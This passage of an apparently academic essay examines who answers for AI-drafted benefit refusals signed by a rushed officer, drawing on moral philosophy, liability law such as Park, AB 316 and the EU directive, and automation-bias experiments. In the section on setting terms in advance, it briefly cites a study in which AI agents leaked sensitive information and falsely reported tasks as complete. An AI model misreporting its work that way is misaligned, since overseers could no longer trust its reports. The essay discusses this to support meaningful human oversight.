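Kiener finds too many responsible people where Matthias and Sparrow found none, a situation he calls responsibility abundance. He imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds up when the road looks clear. Carol, who designed the software, does not know that it will mistake a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had duties to guard against crashes. They each owe an answer, and so may the testers, the safety consultants and the designers of the warning display.

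Each of these people owes a whole answer, not a fraction of one. If two assassins shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for the death. Kiener concludes that responsibility is not like a pie, where more guests mean smaller slices. A minor contribution may weaken a person's obligation to answer, or make it sensible to ask others first, but it does not remove the obligation. Tibebu and Shemtaga's impossibility theorem, which requires everyone's shares to add up to 1, therefore does not apply to answerability.

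People who work with AI often describe the situation differently. An AI engineer told Nguyen and colleagues that because these systems are probabilistic, it is hard to blame anyone. Having many people who owe an answer could produce the same experience. A claimant who writes to twelve people, each of whom truthfully refers her to the other eleven, may get no more of an answer than if there had been nobody to write to.

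Kiener recognises that nobody has the means to question everyone who contributed, but that questioning only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He thinks a volunteer can help, because someone who takes responsibility permits others to hold her answerable, so they do not treat her unjustly by asking her first. This would give a signature a respectable purpose, since an officer could agree to be the person claimants ask without anyone pretending that she had reviewed their files. But an agency that required its most junior staff to sign would be singling them out, and sending claimants to the people who could tell them least.

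Kiener also suggests that if societies made it practical and fair to hold people answerable, they would need blame only where the answers revealed fault. This is harder to accept, because Danaher expects people to want punishment when a machine harms them, and some would still want it after an excellent explanation. Kiener challenges believers in responsibility gaps to say what blame would add. They may struggle to do so, but people would still want to blame someone.

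### Setting the terms in advance

Asking someone to approve each output is even less practical when the software is an AI agent, which pursues a goal through many steps of its own. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she had to approve every action, but if she only reviewed general patterns afterwards, she could miss harms until it was too late. For example, each refusal of a meeting might be reasonable on its own, but over a week the agent might turn away mostly students who need her supervision.

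They therefore move most of her work to before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes what they call a normative agenda, which covers:

- what the agent should achieve, and which aims come first;
- what it may and may not do;
- which values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case;
- when it must stop and hand the decision back to her.

Afterwards, she checks the agent's actions against the agenda and revises the agenda. In the example, she might find that she never told the agent that supervising students matters more than talking to journalists.

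Baum and colleagues argue that when someone delegates work to an agent, guarding against harm consists of setting and revising the terms of the delegation. If the agent harms a student, the head of the group has to answer for whether her agenda was adequate and whether she inspected the results often enough. She might justify what happened, offer an excuse, show that the harm lay outside her duties, deny that the agent caused it, or apologise. The student can demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined a particular meeting. If the agent disregarded a sound agenda, the company that supplied the agent has to answer too.

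Token oversight does not satisfy the duty to guard against harm. Baum and colleagues say that where nobody can genuinely oversee a system, this duty requires people not to deploy it. They cite a study in which working AI agents disclosed sensitive information and reported tasks as complete when they were not, and suggest that systems do not yet allow such oversight. If so, they conclude, high-risk uses should wait. They leave open whether going ahead would also violate the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

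At the benefits agency, most of this work would belong to the managers. They can decide which claims must go to a person and check thousands of refusals for patterns that an officer signing one draft at a time would never see. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to one human overseer, and say it would need further work to cover institutions or several people sharing oversight. They also acknowledge that an employer may restrict what an overseer can put in her agenda. In a large agency, one manager might choose the software, another set the quota and a third handle complaints, so even a good agenda might not settle who has to answer for what.

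### Does a signature that is always given cause the harm?

Because no refusal takes effect until someone signs it, the officer contributes to every refusal she signs, together with the software and the managers who bought it. She might still deny that she meets Kiener's causation condition, since if she signs every draft, her signature can seem more like a processing step than a decision. But an entirely predictable act can still be a cause, as when a porter who opens the gate to everyone who rings the bell lets in a burglar.

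The officer has to answer for a refusal she signed even if a colleague would otherwise have signed it, and the colleague does not. Kiener discusses a similar case, in which a glitch in Dan's settings makes a car speed up, but a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same a little later. Only Dan has to answer for the crash, because only he contributed to what actually happened. The table applies the condition to the officer's arrangement and three others.

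| How the agency handles the signature | Did the officer contribute to the refusal? |
|---|---|
| The draft waits until she signs it | Yes, jointly with others |
| A colleague would sign if she did not | Yes, but the colleague did not |
| The letter goes out after a day unless she objects, and she does nothing | Unclear, because Kiener sets aside the difficulties about omissions |
| The software adds her name without her doing anything | No, so she can deny any part in it |

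In the last two arrangements, the refusal takes effect without her approval, so she is not really a signer, though the claimant may receive an identical letter.

The officer would have signed whatever the system drafted, so her signature does not explain why the system refused one claimant and not the claimant's neighbour. That difference comes entirely from the software and the data it used. The officer can help explain why the agency sends out refusals with so little checking, but the claimant wants to know why the agency refused her.

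### Guarding against errors one cannot detect

The obligation condition is more difficult, because people cannot have a duty to do the impossible, and an officer at the limit of her competence cannot detect a bad forecast. But she can guard against a harm without detecting it, just as a driver who cannot see a child hidden behind a parked van can slow down near parked vans. Without recognising an error in a particular draft, she could pass cases with conflicting medical letters on to someone else, report odd patterns, or ask for an independent test of the system before signing anything more.

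Kiener says such duties depend on a person's role and on the skills she has or others can expect her to have. Suppose a swimming pool hires a lifeguard who cannot swim. She has no duty to dive in, but she has a duty to call for help and tell the manager that she cannot swim. If someone drowns, she has to answer for whether she did those things, and the manager has to answer for hiring her. Likewise, the agency cannot give the officer a duty to prevent every wrong refusal just by writing one into her contract.

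Even these precautions take time. Reviewing two drafts properly would take the officer 80 minutes, in which her managers expect her to sign about 67. In replying to Shoemaker, Kiener assumed that anyone with a duty to guard against a harm had an earlier opportunity to do so, but the officer had very little. Her duty therefore seems to shrink to what she could have done, such as reporting problems and objecting to the quota. The managers had a much better opportunity when they designed her job, so they have much more to answer for. If they cannot find any arrangement that lets people guard against wrong refusals, the rule Baum and colleagues proposed applies to them, and they should not use the system.

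### "I did my best and could not tell"

Suppose a claimant asks the officer to answer for a wrong refusal, and the officer says, "I did my best and could not tell." This is nearly the same as the lorry driver's answer, which Kiener considers sufficient. But the driver can support his answer, because the parents can ask about his speed, his brakes or how much he had slept, and check what he tells them. The accident was also a rare misfortune. If 6 per cent of his journeys ended in a death, nobody would accept that he had done his best, because he should have stopped driving.

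At the same error rate, the officer cannot spot the individual mistakes, but the number of wrong refusals she signs each day is predictable, at about 24. "I could not tell" is therefore a good answer to why she signed a particular draft, but a poor one to why she, or the agency, carried on for months.

Baum and colleagues would classify her reply as an excuse, because it concedes that something went wrong and gives a reason not to blame her for it. A justification would show that there was nothing wrong with the refusal. The reply is still worth something to the claimant, who at least hears from someone involved that the decision was a mistake. It may also satisfy Kiener, who does not think that answering requires a sophisticated or detailed explanation.

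Bovens requires more, because his forum is entitled to an explanation and justification of the officer's conduct. If she passed on the conflicting medical letters, reported a suspicious pattern in March and refused to sign similar drafts until someone investigated, she can give an account that a tribunal can test. If she only signed as fast as her managers required, the tribunal learns almost nothing from "I did my best" about how anyone guarded against the error. She is then mainly admitting that she had no real means of guarding against it. Her admission could still be useful evidence against the managers who gave her the job, but they would have to provide the missing account.

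Answering also takes time. If the officer spent ten minutes with each of the 24 people she wrongly refuses each day, she would need four hours, or half her working day. The agency could save time by sending them all the same letter of apology, but much of Kiener's argument for answering rests on the respect it shows to the person harmed, and a standard letter shows very little.

Strict answerability can identify people who owe the claimant an explanation, but Baum and colleagues treat who should compensate her, and how, as a separate question. With rent to pay after months without an income, she might prefer compensation to an explanation, and might not mind if the person who paid it understood nothing about the forecast.

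## The view that bearing the consequences is enough

The fifth view of the signer starts with a claimant who needs her rent paid more than she needs an explanation. Somebody has to be ready to pay when a decision turns out wrong, and a signature can settle in advance who that is, even if the signer cannot explain the decision.

The view has practical advantages. Victims get money without a long search for a culprit, and people who expect to pay for errors have a reason to prevent them. If the law always names a human payer, nobody can avoid paying by blaming the machine. How well the benefits officer's signature achieves these things depends on who ends up paying and what that person can do about the errors.

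### Liability without fault

In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult for someone harmed by a decision that nobody could check, because the signer may have done everything a reasonable person could. Strict liability removes this difficulty by not requiring the victim to show fault. If a tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour, its owner typically has to pay even if she can prove that the cage was the best available, because she was the one who chose to keep a tiger.

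Like strict liability, Kiener's strict moral answerability doesn't depend on fault, but it requires an answer. Under strict liability, the owner can pay through her insurer and never speak to the neighbour.

Vicarious liability makes even a blameless employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. But the victim usually has to show that the employee did something wrong, so compensation can be harder to get when the employee is blameless. If an officer signed a decision she could not review and was not negligent, her agency may have no wrong of hers to pay for. The victim would then have to show that the agency itself was negligent, perhaps in setting her quota, or find a rule that makes the agency strictly liable.

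Both rules usually put the cost on someone who can afford it and can change how the work is done. That is seldom true of a junior employee. In the best-known case of someone being held personally liable for decisions made by people far below them, the defendant was the head of a large company.

### The president of a supermarket chain

John Park was president of Acme Markets, an American food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors reported that rodents had "actively and extensively inhabited" the food storage areas of Acme's Baltimore warehouse. They returned in March 1972 and found the warehouse cleaner, but some food was still contaminated.

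Prosecutors charged both the company and Park with five counts of a federal food offence. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He said he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and that, after the Baltimore letter, he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive than what they were already doing. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each count. An appeal court overturned the conviction because the jury might have thought it could convict him without any wrongful action by him.

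In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by six votes to three. The majority relied on a 1943 decision, *United States v. Dotterweich*, which allowed Congress to put the risk of prosecution on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". Under this responsible corporate officer rule, prosecutors have to show that an executive's position gave her the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation, and that she failed to do so. They do not have to prove that she knew about it. Her duty includes setting up measures to prevent violations.

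The rule has an important limit for signers. The law does not require what is "objectively impossible", so a defendant can argue that she was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. She has to produce some evidence of this, but the government must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had the power. Park had not asked the judge to instruct the jury on this defense, and the majority doubted that the instruction would have helped him much. They wrote that even if nobody could control day-to-day conditions in 874 shops, he might still have been able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

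The *Park* rule covers American food and drug offences, so it applies to a benefits agency only by analogy. The agency's chief executive is in roughly Park's position because she can change the quota, test the software or stop using it, none of which the officer can do. A prosecutor might reply that the officer could have prevented any wrong refusal by not signing it, but the courts had applied the rule to people with the power to devise whatever measures were needed. If no human could have recognised the bad forecast, the officer has a strong claim to have been powerless, since she could have prevented the error only by blocking every refusal the agency makes.

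*Park* is also weaker support for the fifth view than it first appears. The offence did not require awareness of wrongdoing, yet much of the trial was about whether Park had good reasons to trust his staff. The prosecution introduced the Philadelphia letter to show that he already knew his system of delegation did not work reliably. He had to give an account of relying on other people, as a signer must under the third view, and the jury evidently found his account unconvincing. Justice Stewart, dissenting, called the majority's standard "the language of negligence" and agreed with it, but thought the trial judge had never explained it to the jury.

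### California rules out one excuse

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused a harm by itself. The state assembly passed the final version of the bill that created the section, AB 316, by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

Under the rule, the manufacturer of Matthias's lift could not escape liability by arguing that the machine had learned on its own to leave people stranded. Legislators were able to adopt the rule without deciding whether Matthias was right about moral responsibility, because it only bars defendants from using his argument to avoid paying.

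Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, said it would "help ensure there is accountability in cases where AI causes harm" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). It does less for accountability in Bovens's sense, because it prohibits one defence without requiring anyone to explain a decision. Nor does it introduce strict liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill noted that the state's general rule already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A claimant relying on that rule still has to prove the lack of care, and defendants can still dispute causation or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

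Defendants can also present evidence that other people were at fault, according to a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws. This could hurt signers, because a software company that can no longer blame its product has more reason to blame the person who approved the output. The word "used" seems broad enough to include the benefits officer as well as her agency. The officer can reply that she could not have foreseen the error and that her managers set the quota. AB 316 rules out blaming the machine, but the court still has to decide, in the usual way, which person, if any, has to pay.

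### Europe's rules for defective software

The new European rules come much closer to strict liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will apply to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to update their laws to comply.

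The directive defines software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that one of the recitals mentions AI. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer cannot assume that it has no responsibility for what its system learned in use.

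The people and companies who may have to pay under the directive include manufacturers, makers of defective components, importers and, in some circumstances, distributors, but not an employee who merely approves the product's output. Suppose a hospital's defective software misses a heart murmur, a doctor signs the report, and the patient dies. Under the directive, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the family by pointing out that the doctor should have noticed the murmur. It may be able to recover some of the money from other parties afterwards, if national law allows, but the family does not have to wait for that. At least for compensation, this is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone.

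A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Member states can remove this defence for certain kinds of product. The defence could matter considerably for AI, because manufacturers may argue that some faults in learned systems are undiscoverable.

Most importantly for the benefits claimant, the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, so she would need some other law to claim for months of lost income. The directive counts medically recognised psychological harm as injury, so a claimant who became seriously ill after a refusal might try to bring a claim, but she would have to show that the software was unsafe and not merely inaccurate.

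### Blame and compensation

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes the question of who is to blame when an AI system causes harm from the question of who has to provide compensation. The paper argues that these questions, which people often ask together, require different information and that answering one does not answer the other.

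When a system wrongly refuses a claim, a tribunal deciding whether the officer who signed the refusal is to blame has to find out what she knew, how long she had and whether she could have acted differently. *Park*'s jury faced similar questions, and the mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) had to consider separately whether each party should have prevented a harm and whether it could have. To decide what the agency owes the claimant, the tribunal needs to know that her claim was valid, how much she lost and which rule makes the agency pay. It can establish this from her medical records and bank statements without learning why the system rejected her claim.

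Opaque software is therefore a much smaller obstacle to compensation than to blame. It does hinder a claimant who has to prove a defect. Under European Union law, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult but the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption.

The distinction strengthens the fifth view, because someone who pays can have nothing to explain. It also makes the signature look unnecessary. If the aim is to compensate wrongly refused claimants, the agency can pay them out of its budget, as an airline refunds passengers without holding a crew member liable. The directive also allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when every liable company is insolvent. The signer's own liability is therefore useful only if it improves the decisions.

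### What the officer's liability buys

Suppose the agency has improved its software since the earlier examples, so that only 4 per cent of its 400 daily refusals, or 16 a day, are wrong. If each wrong refusal costs the claimant $5,000, claimants lose $80,000 a day.

Making the officer personally liable for all the consequences gives her a strong reason to find the errors, but it doesn't help her find them. Even at her best, she cannot tell the 16 bad draft refusals from the 384 good ones, so she can only sign or decline to sign. If she rejects half of them at random, she will sign 200, of which about eight will be wrong. The error rate among the refusals she signs will still be about 4 per cent, and she will also have blocked about 192 correct refusals.

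Making the signer liable also gives her a reason to stop signing. Each draft she signs has an expected cost of $200, which is 4 per cent of $5,000. Unless the agency pays her more than that per signature, or punishes her for refusing, she is better off signing nothing. If she earns $50,000 a year and signs everything, she will owe more than her annual salary by the end of the first day. She cannot pay, so the claimants get little or nothing. An insurer could pay them, but it would charge at least $200 a draft in premiums, and somebody would have to pay those too.

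If the deployer, meaning the agency that chose the software and put it to use, were liable, it could spend $20,000 a day on independent tests and on doctors to review cases with conflicting medical evidence. If this halved the errors, damages would fall from $80,000 to $40,000 a day. After paying for the tests and doctors, the agency would be $20,000 a day better off.

If only the officer is liable, the agency has no financial reason to spend $20,000 on this, because the savings would go to her or her insurer. Making the signer liable instead of the deployer therefore removes the incentive from the party that could have acted on it.

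### When the officer can catch a quarter of the errors

The case for holding the officer liable looks stronger if she can spot some of the mistakes. Suppose she could catch a quarter of them, or four a day, with care. The table shows the daily figures, assuming she would also catch a quarter of any errors left after the agency's improvements.

| Who prevents errors | Wrong refusals | Losses to claimants | Agency's spending on prevention | Total |
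|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| The officer | 12 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 plus her extra time |
| The agency | 8 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | 6 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 plus her extra time |

The officer's care is now worth up to $20,000 a day, and a rule that gives her a reason to take care could be sensible. The agency should still make its own improvements, since they would cost $20,000 and reduce losses by a further $30,000. The officer's care would then be worth $10,000, because fewer errors would be left to find.

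Catching four errors a day would be hard, though, because the officer has time to review only 12 drafts properly. If she picked them at random, she would find about one error every two days. To find four a day, she would need a way to choose drafts that were wrong a third of the time, about eight times the usual rate. A list of cases in which a doctor's letter contradicted the forecast might be enough, but the agency would have to produce it, so even here what she can achieve depends largely on decisions made above her.

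Liability could also push her towards the wrong kind of caution. If she pays for wrong refusals but not for benefits paid to people who don't qualify, she will stop any draft that looks slightly doubtful. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe the same problem for intelligence analysts who have to judge whether a country is secretly building nuclear weapons. Analysts will make mistakes however much pressure they are under, because some countries that are building weapons look innocent and some innocent countries look guilty. But pressure can change which mistakes they make. An analyst who expects more trouble for missing a weapons programme than for imagining one will raise more false alarms without getting any better at telling guilty countries from innocent ones.

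### Does accountability make people more careful?

The calculation relied on the assumption that a liable officer who could catch errors would try harder to catch them. Psychologists have studied roughly this question for decades, and their findings are less encouraging than supporters of liability might expect. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can reduce bias, make no difference or make bias worse, depending on the conditions.

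Tetlock summarised the findings in an interview with Government Executive (2017): "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." For accountability to help, people have to know before they decide that they will answer to an audience. They have to respect that audience but not know its views, because if they knew them they could tell it what it wants to hear. They also have to be free of pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

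The benefits officer meets few of these conditions. She knows in advance that a tribunal may question her. But she also knows that her managers want 400 signatures, and by the afternoon she already has the refusals she signed that morning to defend.

Researchers also distinguish accountability for process from accountability for outcomes. An officer is accountable for process if her managers judge how she reached a decision, for instance whether she opened the file and passed on the conflicting letters. She is accountable for outcomes if they judge only whether she was right. A liable signer is accountable for outcomes, since she bears the consequences of a wrong refusal however careful she was.

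Tetlock and Mellers report several objections to judging people by outcomes. It is demoralising when the outcome is outside their control, and it can make them follow the herd or keep defending a bad forecast. People may also improve the measure instead of the work. Managers at Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, adjusted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance, at a cost to the company. An officer who had to pay for every refusal overturned on appeal might similarly find she could save money by making appeals harder.

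However, accountability for process can turn into a ritual, with officers ticking boxes to show that they opened each file. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, challenged the view that judging the process is always better, and Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, found oversights in the research that favours process accountability. The evidence does not rule out paying attention to outcomes, but it gives no support to the idea that penalising bad outcomes reliably produces careful thought.

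### Experiments with automated aids

Most of the research in the 1999 review concerned people dealing with other people. For signers, the more relevant problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests without looking at other evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured this bias in 80 students on a simulated flight. Half had an automated aid that told them about events on their instruments. The aid failed to mention six of 100 events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

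On six other occasions the aid gave the students instructions that their instruments contradicted. They knew the instruments were always right and the aid was sometimes wrong, yet on average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. The aid still raised their overall performance from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. These students could have caught every error by looking at a gauge, so accountability might help people like them.

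Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some participants accountable while they monitored an automated system. These participants missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions, according to Wilkins (2019) in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students who had to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

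Professional pilots were harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes with automated systems that sometimes failed. Telling the pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. A later analysis of the same data found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they flew made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel that way. An employer cannot assume that adding a signature line will produce the same feeling.

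Wilkins tested whether accountability works when nobody in authority is in the room. Forty participants played a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected to account for how they had played in an interview afterwards, while the other half thought nobody was collecting data. The participants who expected an interview shared a significantly different amount, apparently more, since León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) seem to describe the same experiment in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

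These experiments are small, and most used students in simulations. They also fit the fifth view badly. Wilkins's participants expected to be asked about their choices but were not threatened with having to pay for them, and Tetlock's conditions concern the audience to whom people have to explain themselves. The best evidence that accountability makes people careful is therefore evidence about having to explain, which the fifth view says a signer need not do. Large fines may also make people careful, but these studies do not show it.

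### Physicians and a failing AI

Participants in these experiments were able to check all of the aids. Physicians who use diagnostic software are in a more difficult position, because they have relevant skill but may not trust their own judgment over the software's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested how well 48 physicians, a group that included 18 final-year medical students, could detect such software's malfunctions.

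Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with suggestions from an AI that had supposedly been 96 per cent accurate in testing. The researchers lowered its accuracy in stages. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In that final stage, the picture on the screen did not match the sound. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, so, unlike the benefits officer, they were not short of time.

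The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first stage to 58 per cent in the last. Half of them had to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which researchers hoped would keep them alert. This group's unaided diagnoses stayed about as accurate throughout, but many then changed correct answers to match the AI's. In the last stage their accuracy was 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the group that saw the AI's suggestion first. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

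The first stage also raises doubts about the value of a signature. When the AI was working well, it was right 90 per cent of the time by itself, and physicians with the final say lowered this to 81 per cent.

Schlicker and colleagues did not vary whether participants were accountable, so the trial does not rule out that liability would have helped. A physician who expected a lawsuit might have noticed the mismatched pictures, or she might have found it safer to agree with an AI that was supposedly 96 per cent accurate, since a wrong diagnosis is easier to defend if the AI made it too. The participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI. To help, the threat of liability would have had to make them doubt the AI more than themselves, and nothing in the trial suggests that it would have.

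Experience, too, offers only partial protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for rating mammograms. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among the most experienced readers and from 80 per cent to 20 per cent among the least experienced.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest sharing accountability with hospitals and developers, who can watch thousands of results for signs that a system is deteriorating. A hospital might see the proportion of hearts reported as abnormal fall by half in a week, while a physician who saw the same drop among ten patients would put it down to chance. In the calculation for the benefits agency, too, the money was better spent by the organisation that could see the whole pattern.

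### Claimants who never find out

Liability for the deployer therefore seems much more useful than liability for the signer. But its usefulness also depends on how many wronged claimants get compensated, which the fifth view leaves out. The calculation assumed that the agency would pay all 16 claimants wrongly refused each day. Some of them will never learn that the refusal was wrong, and others will not have the energy to appeal. If only a quarter get compensation, the agency pays $20,000 a day instead of $80,000. Halving the errors would then save it $10,000 and cost $20,000, so the agency would lose money by doing it. The improvement saves more than it costs only if more than half of the wronged claimants are compensated.

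How many claimants challenge a wrong refusal will depend partly on what the agency tells them. A claimant who receives only a refusal and an officer's name has very little to go on, but if she learns that the system predicted she would be fit for work within six months, she can send the tribunal a letter from her surgeon. So an agency that explains its decisions badly may bear the consequences of fewer of its mistakes, and have less reason to prevent them.

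The European Union's new rules reflect the same concern, because they rely on disclosure as well as payment. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. If the company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Trade secrets get some protection, but they do not excuse the company from complying. For liability to work, the company has to provide some of the material for an account.

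Even when everyone is compensated, the deployer may decide that paying for errors is cheaper than preventing them. If halving the errors cost $50,000 a day, the agency would save money by continuing to pay $80,000 a day in damages. Economists might call this efficient, provided that $5,000 fully makes up for a wrong refusal. But in *Dotterweich*, the Supreme Court noted that Congress did not want businesses to treat food and drug penalties as a "license fee".

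Payment is also not accountability in Bovens's sense. An insurer that pays for storm damage bears a consequence of the storm, but nobody expects it to justify the damage. The agency made the decision itself, so its claimants can reasonably expect more from it than from an insurer. If the same system wrongly refuses the same woman a year later, a second cheque will cover her rent again, but she will want to know what the agency did after it paid her the first time.

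## Whether a signer can answer with reasons supplied by others

If the agency refuses the same woman twice, she may ask the officer who signed the second letter for the reasons. The officer did not work them out, so would have to get them from the software, the company that built it or the managers who bought it. People often give reasons supplied by others, as a judge does when relying on a pathologist.

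The five views of the signer differ on whether the officer can answer with reasons supplied by others. If she cannot, the critics who think she only absorbs blame are largely right about her. If she can, she may be able to defend the refusal itself as well as her decision to rely on the system. Only someone who thinks that bearing the consequences of mistakes is enough can ignore the question.

### Describing, tracing causes and justifying

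Porter and colleagues use a system that recommends medical treatment to illustrate three kinds of explanation:

- **Descriptive:** the system recommended insulin.
- **Causal:** the insulin brought the patient's glucose down.
- **Normative:** insulin was the right choice, because simpler treatments had failed and it was likely to preserve the patient's life.

Bovens requires people to justify their conduct, so an account has to include normative reasons. The officer can easily describe what happened ("the system drafted a refusal and I signed it"). She might also be able to give a cause ("it would have approved your claim if you had kept your last two appointments"). Neither statement is a reason why the claimant ought to go without the money.

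Explainable AI techniques are meant to help people understand what a model does. Some list the features that most influenced an output, such as a patient's age or weight. Others approximate the model's logic by showing that a different input would have changed the output. Porter and colleagues argue that these techniques provide descriptions and rough causal explanations, but no justification.

A model weights a feature heavily because it correlated with the desired outputs during training, which does not make it a good reason for a decision. Suppose a tool correctly shows that two missed appointments counted most against the claimant. In the agency's old files, people who missed appointments had often found work. This claimant missed hers because she was in hospital, so the refusal is wrong even though the explanation is accurate.

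To justify the refusal, someone has to explain why missed appointments should count against a claim at all. Porter and colleagues think this falls to the people who developed the model or used it for a particular purpose. They warn that people may "hide behind the data" from these tools to avoid the question. The officer could do so unintentionally if she read the tribunal a list of weights, believing that these were reasons.

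### Herbert and April

A more demanding proposal is that the software should supply reasons. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, whose company uses AI to rank job applicants. The system puts April, a black woman, in last place, perhaps because of her race. If the system also rejects her automatically, there may be nobody to hold responsible. They argue roughly as follows:

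1. Somebody should be properly responsible for a decision like this, partly for April's sake and partly because a person who can be blamed has a reason to take care.
2. The developers may have been unable to foresee the discrimination, so often a person has to take each decision, with the system only making a recommendation.
3. That person is responsible only if she can know what she is doing in the relevant sense.
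4. She cannot know this if the recommendation arrives without an explanation.
5. She therefore needs an explanation, and the most suitable kind gives reasons for the recommendation.

The third step depends on the idea that a person can be responsible for an action under one description but not another. If Herbert follows an unexplained ranking, he may be responsible for rejecting April's application but not for discriminating against her, although he did both by clicking the same button. Likewise, the officer knows that she is refusing a claim, but not that she is refusing it because the claimant was in hospital.

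Baum and colleagues are concerned with blame, but their argument applies just as well to explaining. It is strongest when the signer has information the system lacks. They describe a recommendation that is the best possible given the system's information, but terrible given a further fact that only the human knows. If the signer cannot see what the system relied on, she cannot combine it with what she knows. Suppose the officer has heard that a local hospital stopped sending records in March. A draft that cites "no hospital treatment since March" would alert her in seconds, but a bare risk score would not.

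Explanations are therefore more useful for declining to sign than for signing. One bad reason is enough to stop a draft, but five sensible-looking reasons do not show that the system weighed them properly or left nothing out. An officer at the limit of her competence cannot find that out by rereading them. She could use the reasons to catch some mistakes and still be unable to justify the refusals she does sign.

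It is also unclear whether software has reasons to report. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that people can sometimes fittingly explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. They start from the premise that people use such systems because they work so well. Even if they are right, a reason that explains an output may be a bad one. If Herbert had rejected April for her race, he would have had a reason of his own, but a bad one. The signer still has to judge whether the system's reason supports the decision.

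### How an explanation can move the blame

An explanation that the signer cannot use may leave her worse off than having no explanation. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) worry about explanations produced after an opaque model has made its decision. They distinguish such models from those that people can follow from start to finish, such as a simple formula with readable variables.

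One worry is that such explanations make software look like someone to blame. On one philosophical account, blaming a person means responding to the reasons she acted on, so people may respond the same way to a system that appears to give its reasons. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. People who blame the software may overlook its developers.

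Explanations can also create a false impression of control. If the agency tells the claimant that she would have received benefits had she kept two more appointments, she may seem to have controlled the outcome. Lima and colleagues think designers could exploit this impression to scapegoat the people affected by the decisions.

The same reasoning applies to the signer. Before the agency installs an explanation tool, the officer can truthfully say that nobody told her why the system had refused a claim. Afterwards, the agency can reply that her screen showed the five main factors and she approved them. She can no longer use that excuse, and she has no more time than before. If she spends 30 of her 72 seconds reading the factors, she has 42 left for everything else.

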